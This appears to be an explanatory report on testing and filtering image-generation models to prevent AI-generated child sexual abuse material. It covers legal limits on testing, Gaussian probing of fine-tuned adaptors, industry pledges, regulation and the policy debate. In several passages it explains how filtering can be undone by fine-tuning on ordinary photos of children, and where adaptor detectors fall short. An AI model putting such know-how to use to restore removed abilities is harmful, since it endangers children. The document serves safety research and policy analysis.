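The simplest way to test child filtering would be to prompt the filtered model for abuse images and count how many it produced. OpenAI tests its image generator's safeguards this way for violence and other forbidden content. But generating CSAM is a crime in most countries, even as part of a safety test, so researchers have to use substitutes. Creţu and colleagues, for example, used images of a child wearing glasses.

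### The legal position in the United States

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026) points out that trying to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions, regardless of the reason or whether the attempt succeeds. A tester could therefore break the law by prompting a model for CSAM, even if filtering had left the model unable to produce it.

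Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found that as of September 2025 federal law did not protect companies or researchers who test whether models can generate CSAM. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a tester there could still face federal charges. NCMEC was the only organisation with federal authorisation to handle the material. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that even Thorn avoids some tests it would like to run because it is unclear which parts of the work are legally risky.

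Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford wants Congress to pass a narrow "safe harbour" law that would let technology companies test their models without fear of prosecution. The Department of Justice could instead publish a promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith research on computer security, or the president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than a law, but a later administration could withdraw it.

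One objection is that offenders might pose as safety researchers. To address this, Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would make the exemption harder to abuse but would also exclude independent academics, who have produced most of the public evidence on filtering. She has also met political resistance from people who see any such protection as a favour to large technology companies.

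Few companies say publicly how they test for CSAM, possibly because they fear the legal consequences. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but it did not describe their methods. Outsiders therefore can't judge how thorough such tests are.

### The British testing defence

Britain has chosen to let the government authorise individual testers. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers who created illegal images during a test could be prosecuted (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Developers therefore couldn't tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked (UK Government, *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*).

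The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests for CSAM. The government replaced it with a broader one that also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and other content that assists child abuse, such as advice on grooming (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* web page.

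The testing provisions are sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. They allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. A tester has no defence until the regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. Parliament must approve the regulations but not each authorisation. The regulations can charge fees, set conditions and make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine.

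The Act covers two kinds of test. One investigates whether somebody made or adapted a technology to produce illegal material. The other examines whether a technology can be used to produce it, which is what a developer would want to know about a filtered model. The list of offences includes a new offence of making or adapting a generator of child abuse images, so the regulations could also protect a tester who fine-tunes a filtered model to see how well the filtering still works.

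The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, such as developers and charities, to carry out this testing. Most companies have until now had to use "indirect and imperfect methods", according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. AISI is helping to design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing. It also warns that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially of open-weight models.

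An authorised tester could measure the query count for CSAM itself, so nobody would have to guess how well a result about glasses applies to CSAM. But the tester could hardly show the images to hundreds of people recruited online, as Creţu and colleagues did with theirs. A few trained analysts would have to decide whether the person in each image looked under 18, and the raters in the glasses experiment often disagreed about that.

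### Developers' liability for what users generate

A developer who can't test a model may still be legally responsible for what people do with it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk under German law. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed hypothetical cases, with each pair working separately before they resolved their differences. In the basic case, a user downloads a general-purpose image model and generates realistic CSAM with it.

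They concluded that the user is the main offender, but that the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. That person could be a researcher, an independent developer or a company's legal representative, since German law doesn't hold companies themselves criminally liable. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, not just carelessness, though it can be enough that the person recognised the risk of abuse and accepted it.

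A developer's best protection is state-of-the-art safeguards. If these reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, a charge of aiding and abetting is unlikely to succeed. Missing or outdated safeguards may suggest that the developer accepted the risk. Banning CSAM in the terms of use doesn't protect the developer, and prosecutors could use the ban as evidence that the developer foresaw the abuse. If someone else modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to the last person who modified it, but the original developer could still be liable.

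The safeguards have to be state of the art when the user gets access to the model. For a hosted model, that means at every request, and the company can keep improving its checks. A downloadable model has to meet the same standard at each download, which may be years after release. A researcher might filter a training set with the best detector of 2026 and leave the model in a permanent archive. By 2031 the filter could be badly out of date, and the researcher might be unable to replace the file.

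Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise developers to keep illegal content out of the training data, a much narrower measure than removing every image of a child. They also recommend adversarial testing, which is legally difficult for developers because the most direct way to test a safeguard against CSAM is to try to generate it.

The analysis is one group's interpretation, and its authors knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI. They do cite a 1998 precedent, in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year. By contrast, the UK Government says in a factsheet that its new offence concerning image generators targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

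### Inferring the ability from its parts

Thorn suggests a test that avoids illegal images. A tester prompts the model separately for clothed children and for nude adults. If the model can depict both, the tester presumes, following Thorn's reasoning as Mithani reports it, that it can also generate CSAM.

The experiments on composition make this presumption sensible. It can be wrong about a particular model because composition sometimes fails, as it did in one experiment by Okawa and colleagues. But wrongly treating a safe model as dangerous does less harm than the opposite mistake.

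The test is less useful for judging a filter because it gives only a yes or no answer. The filtered CC3M model still produced an image that raters thought showed a child wearing glasses in more than a fifth of attempts, so it would count as able to depict children. If it could also depict nude adults, the test would give it the same result as a model trained on unfiltered data, even though the filter had made children harder to generate.

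A tester could roughly estimate the combined success rate by multiplying the two separate rates. Suppose a model depicts nude adults in 50% of attempts, and filtering reduces its success at depicting children from 80% to 20%. The estimated combined rate falls from 40% to 10%, and the query count rises from 6 to 29. This assumes that the two abilities don't affect each other, which may well be false, and in most countries nobody could lawfully check the estimate.

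A negative result isn't conclusive either, because a model that fails repeatedly may still succeed later, and fine-tuning can add the missing ability. Mithani notes that it isn't clear whether removing both children and nudity from the training data would fully prevent a model from generating CSAM.

### Gaussian probing

Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity without generating an image. Suriyakumar and colleagues, including three researchers at Thorn, developed Gaussian probing to screen adaptors, the small add-ons that lightweight fine-tuning produces. Offenders train and exchange adaptors that generate abuse imagery, sometimes of a particular child.

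The software loads an adaptor into its base model and feeds in random noise without a prompt. While the denoising network processes the noise, the software records the network's activations in selected layers. It averages them over the denoising steps and over many samples of noise. In the simplest version, the resulting description of an adaptor Δ is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

where Hₜ is the set of activations at step t of T, and νⱼ is one of m noise samples. The software never converts the result into an image. A simple classifier, trained on adaptors whose purpose is already known, then uses this description to predict what the new adaptor is for.

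The method works because training on one kind of image shifts the model's internal activity in a way that can be measured even without a prompt. A classifier could also examine the numbers stored in the adaptor directly, but Suriyakumar and colleagues found that such a classifier can rely on irrelevant differences. On a public sharing site, for instance, adaptors for adult content tended to change the model more than harmless ones did.

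To see how much the adaptors' size affected the results, the researchers rescaled the adaptors so that the classifiers could not use it. They measured performance as the probability that a classifier ranks a random adult-content adaptor above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score fell from 0.920 to 0.832 for the classifier that used the stored numbers and rose from 0.924 to 0.943 for Gaussian probing.

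For the main test, authorised organisations gave the team a way to run the method on adaptors specialised for CSAM without the team possessing them. The comparison group was around a thousand ordinary and adult-content adaptors from a public site. Gaussian probing identified every abuse adaptor for all three base models:

| Base model | Abuse adaptors tested | Abuse adaptors detected | Highest plausible miss rate | Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged |
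|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% | under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 8% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% | 4.2% |

The fourth column follows from the sample sizes. If the method missed 15% of abuse adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it would still have about a 5% chance of catching 18 out of 18. Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes the method as "100 percent accurate", but that figure is the detection rate and doesn't count false alarms. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution that they aren't claiming near-perfect detection in practice.

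The method also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult-content adaptors as abuse adaptors. Some of these flags may have been correct, since the researchers can't rule out that the people who made the adaptors had used abuse images. The false positive rate was higher for ordinary FLUX adaptors, possibly because security and computing constraints limited the team to 4 noise samples for that model, compared with 512 for the others.

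Even a 1% false positive rate would cause problems at a large site. Suppose users upload 100,000 adaptors in a month and 100 of them are specialised for abuse. The method would flag those 100 and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only one flag in eleven would be right. In most countries, a moderator couldn't lawfully settle the doubtful cases by prompting the model. The flags would still help moderators decide which uploads to hold back and investigate in other ways.

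Other researchers will find the main result hard to check because the team withheld where the abuse adaptors came from and how they were verified. The team had good reason to do this, since such details could help offenders find the models. The team also tried only one way of disguising an adaptor. It decided against tuning the noise to improve detection, because tuned noise might lead the model to generate CSAM, and a court might see the tuning as intent to do so.

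### Why Gaussian probing can't certify a filtered model

Gaussian probing detects whether somebody has specialised a model for abuse, but it doesn't test whether a filtered base model can produce abuse images. A general-purpose model may be able to do so without specialisation, just by combining concepts it learned separately. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave base models to future work.

The method would be difficult to extend to base models because the classifier learns from labelled examples. Many thousands of adaptors exist, and people can often tell what each is for. There are far fewer base models, and labelling one as able or unable to generate CSAM would first require a reliable test of whether it can.

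The method could also miss fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children, the kind that undid child filtering. An adaptor trained on such pictures isn't specialised for abuse, so a classifier working as intended should pass it as harmless. Yet someone could add it to a filtered model that still depicts adult sexual content and restore what the filter removed. Suriyakumar and colleagues explicitly exclude combinations of adaptors and merged models from their method's scope.

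### What partial cleaning can guarantee

No lawful test can determine whether a filtered model is safe, so Kale and colleagues want a formal guarantee of what partial data cleaning achieves. They think it is difficult to remove all abuse images, partly because checking images by hand would harm the people doing the checking.

A useful guarantee might state that if no more than k images of children remain in the training data, no prompt can produce a recognisable child with a probability above some tiny value. Existing research doesn't come close to supporting such a guarantee. The imitation thresholds that Verma and colleagues estimated are averages over celebrities and artistic styles, so they don't rule out an unusual prompt that produces a recognisable child. A guarantee would also have to cover images of children that the model could derive from pictures of adults. It would apply only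 to the model as released, because fine-tuning would change the model.

Without such a guarantee, experiments with proxy concepts can show that a method fails but can't prove that it works against CSAM. Kale and colleagues also call for standard assessments so that results from different models are comparable. A fixed set of tests would soon go out of date as offenders changed their methods, and its scores might reflect a model's general ability more than its safety. Outside auditors would need access to the whole system, including its filters and monitoring, and companies may have little incentive to provide it.

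### Effects on the people who review the images

Even if the law allowed direct testing everywhere, someone might still have to look at the results. Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to CSAM can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. Earlier research has documented the harm to content moderators, police officers and people who label data. Kale and colleagues list the effect of AI-generated CSAM on people who test models as an open question.

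Testing could produce a large amount of illegal material. If an authorised tester repeated the glasses experiment with CSAM, again with 900 images and about five ratings of each, and the success rate on CC3M stayed the same, the filtered model would produce about 200 abuse images, which people would view about 1,000 times in total. The tester would also need the unfiltered model for comparison, and it would produce at least 700 more.

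Review tools can blur images to protect the viewer, but blurring may also hide how old a person looks. Automated systems for attacking and grading image models already exist and could take over some of the work. Kale and colleagues think human testers are still necessary, because image models are especially vulnerable to unusual prompts and offenders quickly find new ones. Automated grading can also be badly wrong, as it was in the glasses experiment.

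## Pledges, laws and the debate over filtering

Charities, governments and developers have to decide what to do about training data, even though nobody can yet prove that a filtered model is safe. Nearly all of them agree that abuse images must be removed from the data, but only a few ask developers to do anything about ordinary pictures of children, and compliance with those requests is voluntary.

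### The Safety by Design pledge

In April 2024, ten companies committed to the child-safety principles of Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July. Companies could accept the general principles alone or the detailed recommendations as well, and Stability AI accepted both.

The pledge is much firmer about abuse images than about ordinary pictures of children. Each company promises to work on "detecting and removing" abuse and exploitation material in its training data, and to report confirmed CSAM to the authorities. For datasets that contain both images of children and adult sexual content, it promises only to work on "addressing the risk". A developer could leave the training data as it is and argue that a good prompt filter addresses the risk.

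Thorn had earlier proposed something stricter. While the guide was still in preparation, Thorn sent a summary to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was collecting comments on synthetic content. That summary, *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, told developers of both closed and open models not to include children in datasets that contain adult sexual content. The stated objective was to make it impossible for anyone to create sexual content with children in it. The published recommendation covers only open-source models and asks for "best efforts".

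The working group that wrote the guide included representatives of AI companies, which may explain the change. The change also makes practical sense because a company that runs a closed-weight model can check prompts and images, unlike the developer of a downloadable model.

Under the draft, model-sharing sites were also not to host any model that could generate CSAM on request until somebody had fixed it. If no fix was practical, the site could run the model on its own servers but not offer it for download. Since a model that can depict both children and adult sexual content may well be able to combine them, this rule could have ended downloads of many general-purpose image models.

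The cover of Thorn's guide names Hugging Face, Inflection and Teleperformance among the companies that helped write it, but none of them was among the eleven that had signed the pledge by 2025. Hugging Face's absence matters most because so many developers distribute open-weight models through its site.

Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff told TechTarget that the goal is for models to be "not capable of producing this type of abuse material". A best-efforts rule with no minimum detection rate falls far short of that goal. Portnoff then described the recommendations more modestly, as a way to make models "less capable".

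Thorn cites a real model as well as laboratory experiments as evidence that separation matters. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), a coalition of companies and non-profits, it called one early open-weight model "uniquely high risk" because the training data contained CSAM and combined explicit images of adults with harmless images of minors. Offenders favoured that model, but it was also free to download and widely modified, so its popularity with them doesn't show how much the training data contributed.

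### What the signatories reported

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended a progress report every three months. Only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to that, according to Portnoff. The other eight, which include all the largest companies, chose to report once a year.

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) contains the first report on all eleven companies, covering April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey, link to their own published reports, or both. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI provided only links. Thorn did not audit any of the answers.

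The table shows what companies with their own training data said in the survey. The last row comes from Stability AI's report for the same period.

| Company | Abuse images | Sexual content in general | Separating children from sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Was setting up hash matching | Had begun to filter images from web crawls | Not mentioned |
| Google | Hash matching and classifiers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
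| Meta | Filters all sources except those it exempts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Metaphysic | People review every item | Detects it | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Excludes websites known for illegal content | Removes all nudity | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Removes them, method not given | Removes "other harmful content" | Not mentioned |
| Stability AI | Hash lists, on part of the data | Classifiers | Not mentioned |

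Metaphysic, which works with footage from film studios, was the only one to report separation. Some of the others may achieve the same result without calling it separation. If Mistral AI really removes all nudity, its data can't contain much adult sexual content for a model to combine with children. But neither Mistral AI nor Anthropic offered a model that generates images during the reporting period, so their filters are weak evidence about image models in use. Mistral AI relied on Black Forest Labs, which is not a signatory, for image generation.

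Meta exempts a source from filtering if people have reviewed all of it, or if Meta has evidence that the platform it came from screens for CSAM. The evidence can include the platform's terms of use and its public statements about moderation. This is a weak test because the abuse images that Thiel found through LAION-5B came partly from mainstream social media sites, which generally prohibit such material.

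Google described several stages of filtering and said that many of its datasets come from sources with their own protections, such as Google Search, from which it removed over a million web addresses for CSAM in 2024. It also disclosed that it had found "a number of instances" of CSAM while preparing training data in 2025 and had reported them to NCMEC before training, which shows that protections at the source don't catch everything. Google didn't give the number of instances or the size of the datasets, so nobody can compare its data with Amazon's or LAION's.

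Mistral AI said it had audited 100% of its datasets for abuse and exploitation material. Portnoff and Simpson note in a footnote that this figure refers to Mistral's filter for sexual content in general. Abuse images can look different from commercial pornography, for instance because the photographer used poor equipment or hid the location. Exploitation material may also show a clothed child in a sexualised pose, which a nudity filter is not designed to flag.

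Portnoff marks the training-data commitment as "not applicable" for Civitai and Invoke because neither company develops its own models. Yet both had helped found the Open Model Initiative, which planned to train a model without images of children. Neither mentioned that project in its answer on training data. Civitai's site also depends on models that other people trained, and the pledge does not require Civitai to find out what was in the training data for those models.

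The companies gave much more exact figures for their running services than for their training data. By January 2025 Civitai had counted 252,511 prompts that broke its rules, or 0.027% of all requests, and 178 AI-generated abuse images among its outputs. It said its output detectors were 75% to 80% accurate. Only Metaphysic gave an accuracy figure for any detector used on training data, and Mistral AI declined to publish one.

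After the first year, Thorn drew two lessons about training data in its blog post *Safety by Design* (2025), which has the same title as the progress report. The first is that a general filter for adult content can miss abuse images, so developers need specialised tools. Thorn sells such tools and has an interest in this conclusion. LAION's experience partly supports it, since its ordinary sexual-content classifier gave most of the matched abuse images very high scores but left some below the cutoff.

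The second lesson is that removing abuse images "isn't enough", because a model may still combine harmless pictures of children with adult sexual content. Thorn wants more companies to deal with this, in text models as well as image models, and says developers of open-weight models should clean their training data as thoroughly as developers of closed ones. In effect, Thorn was admitting eighteen months after the pledge that most signatories had not shown what they were doing to keep images of children separate from adult sexual content.

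### What image developers leave out

Stability AI has the greatest need to explain how it filters its training data because people can download its main models. In its transparency report, the company says it avoids taking data from adult websites and the dark web, and filters its training data with classifiers for sexual content. It also compared "a subset" of its current data with hash lists from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation, and found no CSAM.

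The result is hard to interpret without the size of the subset. LAION removed 2,236 links from 5.85 billion, or about one in 2.6 million. At that rate, a subset of a million images would probably contain no matches even if the data were no cleaner than LAION's. A subset of a hundred million would contain about 38, so finding none would suggest that the data were cleaner.

The company had pledged to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content, but its transparency report doesn't say whether it did, or whether ordinary pictures of children remain in the training data. The company most likely relies on removing the adult sexual content. Its testing is consistent with this, because it prompts its models for adult nudity and sexual activity as a stand-in for CSAM. It reports that it tested every model this way and found no problems. A British police unit also tested Stable Diffusion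 3 before release and could not generate CSAM with it.

Those tests cover the models as Stability AI released them, so they don't show what a user could add by fine-tuning. The company doesn't publish the number of prompts or the miss rate of its classifiers.

Among companies with closed-weight models, OpenAI removes abuse and exploitation material, while Runway keeps out all sexual content. Runway is not a signatory but says its approach closely follows Thorn's principles. Neither company claims to remove ordinary pictures of children.

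To judge any of these filters, an outsider would need at least the detection rate, the false positive rate, the number of images checked, and an estimate of how many images of children remain. None of the survey answers on training data provides all four. They also omit whether the filter covered the data used to train the text encoder and other ready-made parts, through which a model might still learn something about children. Publishing these facts would reveal little to offenders, since knowing a filter's detection rate is not enough to get around it.

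### Guidance from government bodies

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Thorn published *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*, a joint protocol for developers and sites that host models on preventing AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse (AI-G CSEA). Thorn (2025) describes it as an expansion of the Safety by Design principles that covers training, release, hosting and moderation.

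The protocol includes measures to reduce the risk that someone can prompt or adapt a model to generate CSAM. But AISI lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data as an unsolved technical problem. Even removing abuse images, the least controversial request, therefore depends on methods that the protocol's publishers consider inadequate.

In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked the British government whether it would make the protocol mandatory for all AI developers. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that "no option is off the table" but made no commitment (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already signed up to earlier forms of the guidance, though the pledge they signed was to "address" the risk of mixed data.

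NIST's 2024 guidance on synthetic content, AI 100-4, covers AI-generated CSAM. Thorn says its early feedback helped shape the document. NIST doesn't set binding rules for AI companies, so it can only recommend that they clean their datasets.

The European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to law. Signing it is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Thorn, which contributed to the code, says it has companies document how they remove CSAM from training data and treat CSAM as a systemic risk. Thorn counts these provisions as wins. The documentation gives regulators something to examine, but the duty to provide it sets no standard for how well the removal must work. The provisions Thorn describes concern abuse images, not ordinary photographs of children.

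Thorn has also led work on a technical standard with IEEE, the engineering body that sets Wi-Fi standards. In September 2025 the working group voted to put its draft to a ballot. A standard could make audits easier by giving auditors a fixed list of practices to check.

Voluntary guidance may also gain some legal force. In the kind of German case that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues analysed, a prosecutor could cite a published protocol as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

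### What the law requires

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The term covers programs, electronic information and services made or adapted to create child abuse images or help create them. The maximum sentence is five years. The image-generator sections had not come into force by late August 2026.

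The offence targets fine-tuned models that produce AI-generated abuse images. British law already prohibited the images but not the models, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Internet Watch Foundation had found a web page with links to models fine-tuned to generate images of 128 named victims.

The Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to filter their training data. A model trained on billions of assorted web images isn't "made" for abuse, even if someone can misuse it. A developer that stored abuse images in a dataset could still break the older law against possessing them. Neither rule covers ordinary photographs of children.

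Someone can defeat child filtering by fine-tuning a filtered model on lawful photographs of children. The offence seems to cover this when the purpose is to make abuse images, because the person has adapted the model for that use. An illustrator who fine-tunes a model in the same way to draw schoolchildren commits no offence, so prosecutors will have to prove the purpose, which is hard when the training pictures are innocent and the work is done on a private computer.

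A model-sharing site isn't liable for an image generator uploaded by a user if the site didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. People charged with possessing or supplying a generator can defend themselves by proving that they had no cause to suspect what it was. If a company commits the offence, directors and managers who consented to it are liable as well.

EU criminal law has been slower. In 2024 the European Commission proposed revising the directive on child sexual abuse to deal with AI-generated material, and in March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation was still urging lawmakers to ban such material and the tools for making it. Such a ban would target images, offenders and specialised tools, but would not by itself require developers to remove family photographs from a dataset.

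As introduced in 2025, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, a US Senate bill on training data, would have NIST write voluntary practices for developers to find and remove CSAM. It doesn't call for removing other images of children.

One existing US law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, applies to ordinary pictures of children in some circumstances. According to Thorn's guide, a website needs a parent's consent under the act to collect certain personal information from children under 13 to train models. Because the rule concerns information that a service collects from the child, it seems to offer little protection to a child whose parent or school posted a photograph that a crawler later copied.

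### Child-safety groups and the demand for safety by design

Child-safety groups agree that developers should build protection into a model before release. Their best argument is that developers can't repair a model once people have downloaded it, and a later fix doesn't help a child whose face already appears in an abuse image. The Internet Watch Foundation adds that voluntary measures have not been enough. It wants Britain to pass an AI Bill that makes safety testing compulsory before release, and notes that permitting companies to test is "not the same as requiring" it.

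In a Savanta survey of 2,204 British adults in March 2026, more than four in five wanted the government to regulate AI so that systems are safe by design. But that phrase is easy to agree with, and the result doesn't show whether people would accept an image generator that can't draw their children.

The foundation asks developers to screen their training data using its lists of known abuse material, which now contain over three million hashes. This would be worthwhile but limited, since an earlier version of the list matched only 18 links in LAION's dataset. Removing ordinary pictures of children is not among the foundation's main demands. Thorn wants developers to remove more than abuse images, but its separation principle still lets them keep pictures of children if they remove the pornography.

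The foundation's proposed test, which would require proof that a system "cannot be adapted to generate CSAM" before it goes on sale, is far more demanding than its request about data. Taken literally, the test would probably keep every capable open-weight image model off the market, because fine-tuning can add concepts that a model has never seen. Some campaigners might welcome that, but a government that didn't would need a weaker test, perhaps based on how much time and money the adaptation takes.

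### Developers who would rather remove sexual content

Most developers that describe a broad filter have chosen to remove sexual content, for good reasons. The same filter also makes it harder to create fake nudes of adults, and the finished model can still illustrate a schoolbook. A company selling to businesses loses few customers by refusing to make pornography. Mistral AI says it removes all nudity without analysing the images further so that its staff see as little disturbing material as possible.

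Sexual content is also easier to detect than children, as Metaphysic's experience suggests. Developers of image models can run a sexual-content classifier over billions of pictures fairly cheaply, but the best child detectors in Creţu and colleagues' tests wrongly flagged many pictures of adults.

The main objection to removing sexual images is that "sexual" is a matter of degree. Removing only pornography leaves many revealing pictures in the training data, while removing all nudity also takes out nude paintings, medical images and photos of breastfeeding mothers.

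The other objection is that users can add back what a developer filtered out. Many people lawfully fine-tune open-weight models to produce adult sexual images and share the resulting models. If the developer removed only sexual images from the training data, the original model can still depict children, and an offender may find a shared version that can also produce sexual images. Removing only images of children has a similar weakness, because someone may fine-tune the model to depict them and share that version. If both were removed, both abilities would have to be restored, but developers dislike paying for two filters and losing two groups of users.

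### Users who object to either removal

Users of open-weight models often object to both filters. Their strongest argument is that nearly everything people make with these models is lawful, and a camera manufacturer doesn't disable its cameras because some people photograph crimes. They say the law should instead punish the people who make abuse images or build tools for them, which is broadly how the British offence works.

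Critics also argue that filtering hinders honest users more than offenders. An artist loses the ability to generate pictures of children or to draw the human body well, while a patient offender can restore the missing concept or keep using an older model. Users who complained about Stable Diffusion 2.0 made this argument, and experiments on fine-tuning largely support the claim that a missing concept can be restored.

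Child-safety groups can reply to the comparison with cameras that a model can produce thousands of abuse images from a description alone, whereas a camera can't produce one unless a child is present. Police also can't investigate every private computer. Filters can be reversed, but few sexual versions of Stable Diffusion 2.x exist. Even allowing for that model's general unpopularity, this counts against the claim that filters inconvenience only innocent users.

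The objection to removing sexual content from training data is stronger than the objection to removing abuse images. Hardly any user defends abuse images, and deleting confirmed ones takes nothing of value from artists. People arguing about "censorship" of training data often fail to distinguish between the two kinds of removal.

### Privacy as a reason of its own

Privacy advocates such as Caetano and colleagues object that the children in the photographs never consented to the use of their images for training. In their view, a company had no right to take the photographs, even if the finished model can't depict a child.

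Whether filtering succeeds depends on whether its goal is to prevent misuse or to protect privacy. The best detector in the CC3M tests would find about 151,000 of the 161,000 images of children. Removing only those may come close to failing at preventing misuse, but it would still protect the privacy of everyone in them. That benefit would remain even if somebody fine-tuned the filtered model to draw children, because training on other photographs doesn't restore the deleted ones.

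The privacy argument has difficulties too. LAION responded that deleting a link leaves the photograph online, where the next crawler will find it. Removing images also does not change models already trained on them. To find the children, a developer has to analyse everyone's pictures, including their faces and apparent ages, which is itself an intrusion that nobody agreed to.

Requiring consent might be a better rule than removing images of children. A company could license photographs from families or agencies, as Metaphysic does when it requires studios to get permission from the people they film. This would satisfy many privacy advocates, but it would do almost nothing to prevent misuse because the resulting model could still generate images of children. Privacy advocates and campaigners against AI-generated abuse material want some of the same photographs deleted, but they would disagree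 about a dataset of families who had consented.

### Researchers who want proof first

Filtering had weak results in Creţu and colleagues' experiments, and researchers who take those results seriously worry that developers will trust it too much. A developer that believes its filter has made a model safe may release the weights publicly, or spend less on checks that would work better. Filtering a web-scale dataset also takes a lot of computing and deletes many harmless pictures. It is reasonable to ask how much filtering protects children before a government requires it.

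Supporters of filtering can answer that this standard of proof may be impossible to meet. The law prevents most researchers from running the decisive test, and none of the alternatives has a formal guarantee. Waiting for proof would favour companies that do nothing. Even a small obstacle might deter a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate, though perhaps not a committed offender.

The two sides of the debate overlap. Portnoff writes the progress reports on the pledge and co-wrote the list of open problems, which includes the value of partial cleaning. Thorn recommends separation as a precaution and supports research into whether it works. Those positions are consistent with each other, but they are somewhat at odds with the guide's rating of separation as a "significant", game-changing measure.

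Even without proof that filtering works, a government could require developers to publish how many images their filters miss and how many they wrongly remove, and to repeat the glasses experiment on their own models before and after fine-tuning. Neither requires anyone to create an illegal image, and the signatories to the 2024 pledge could start doing both without a new law.
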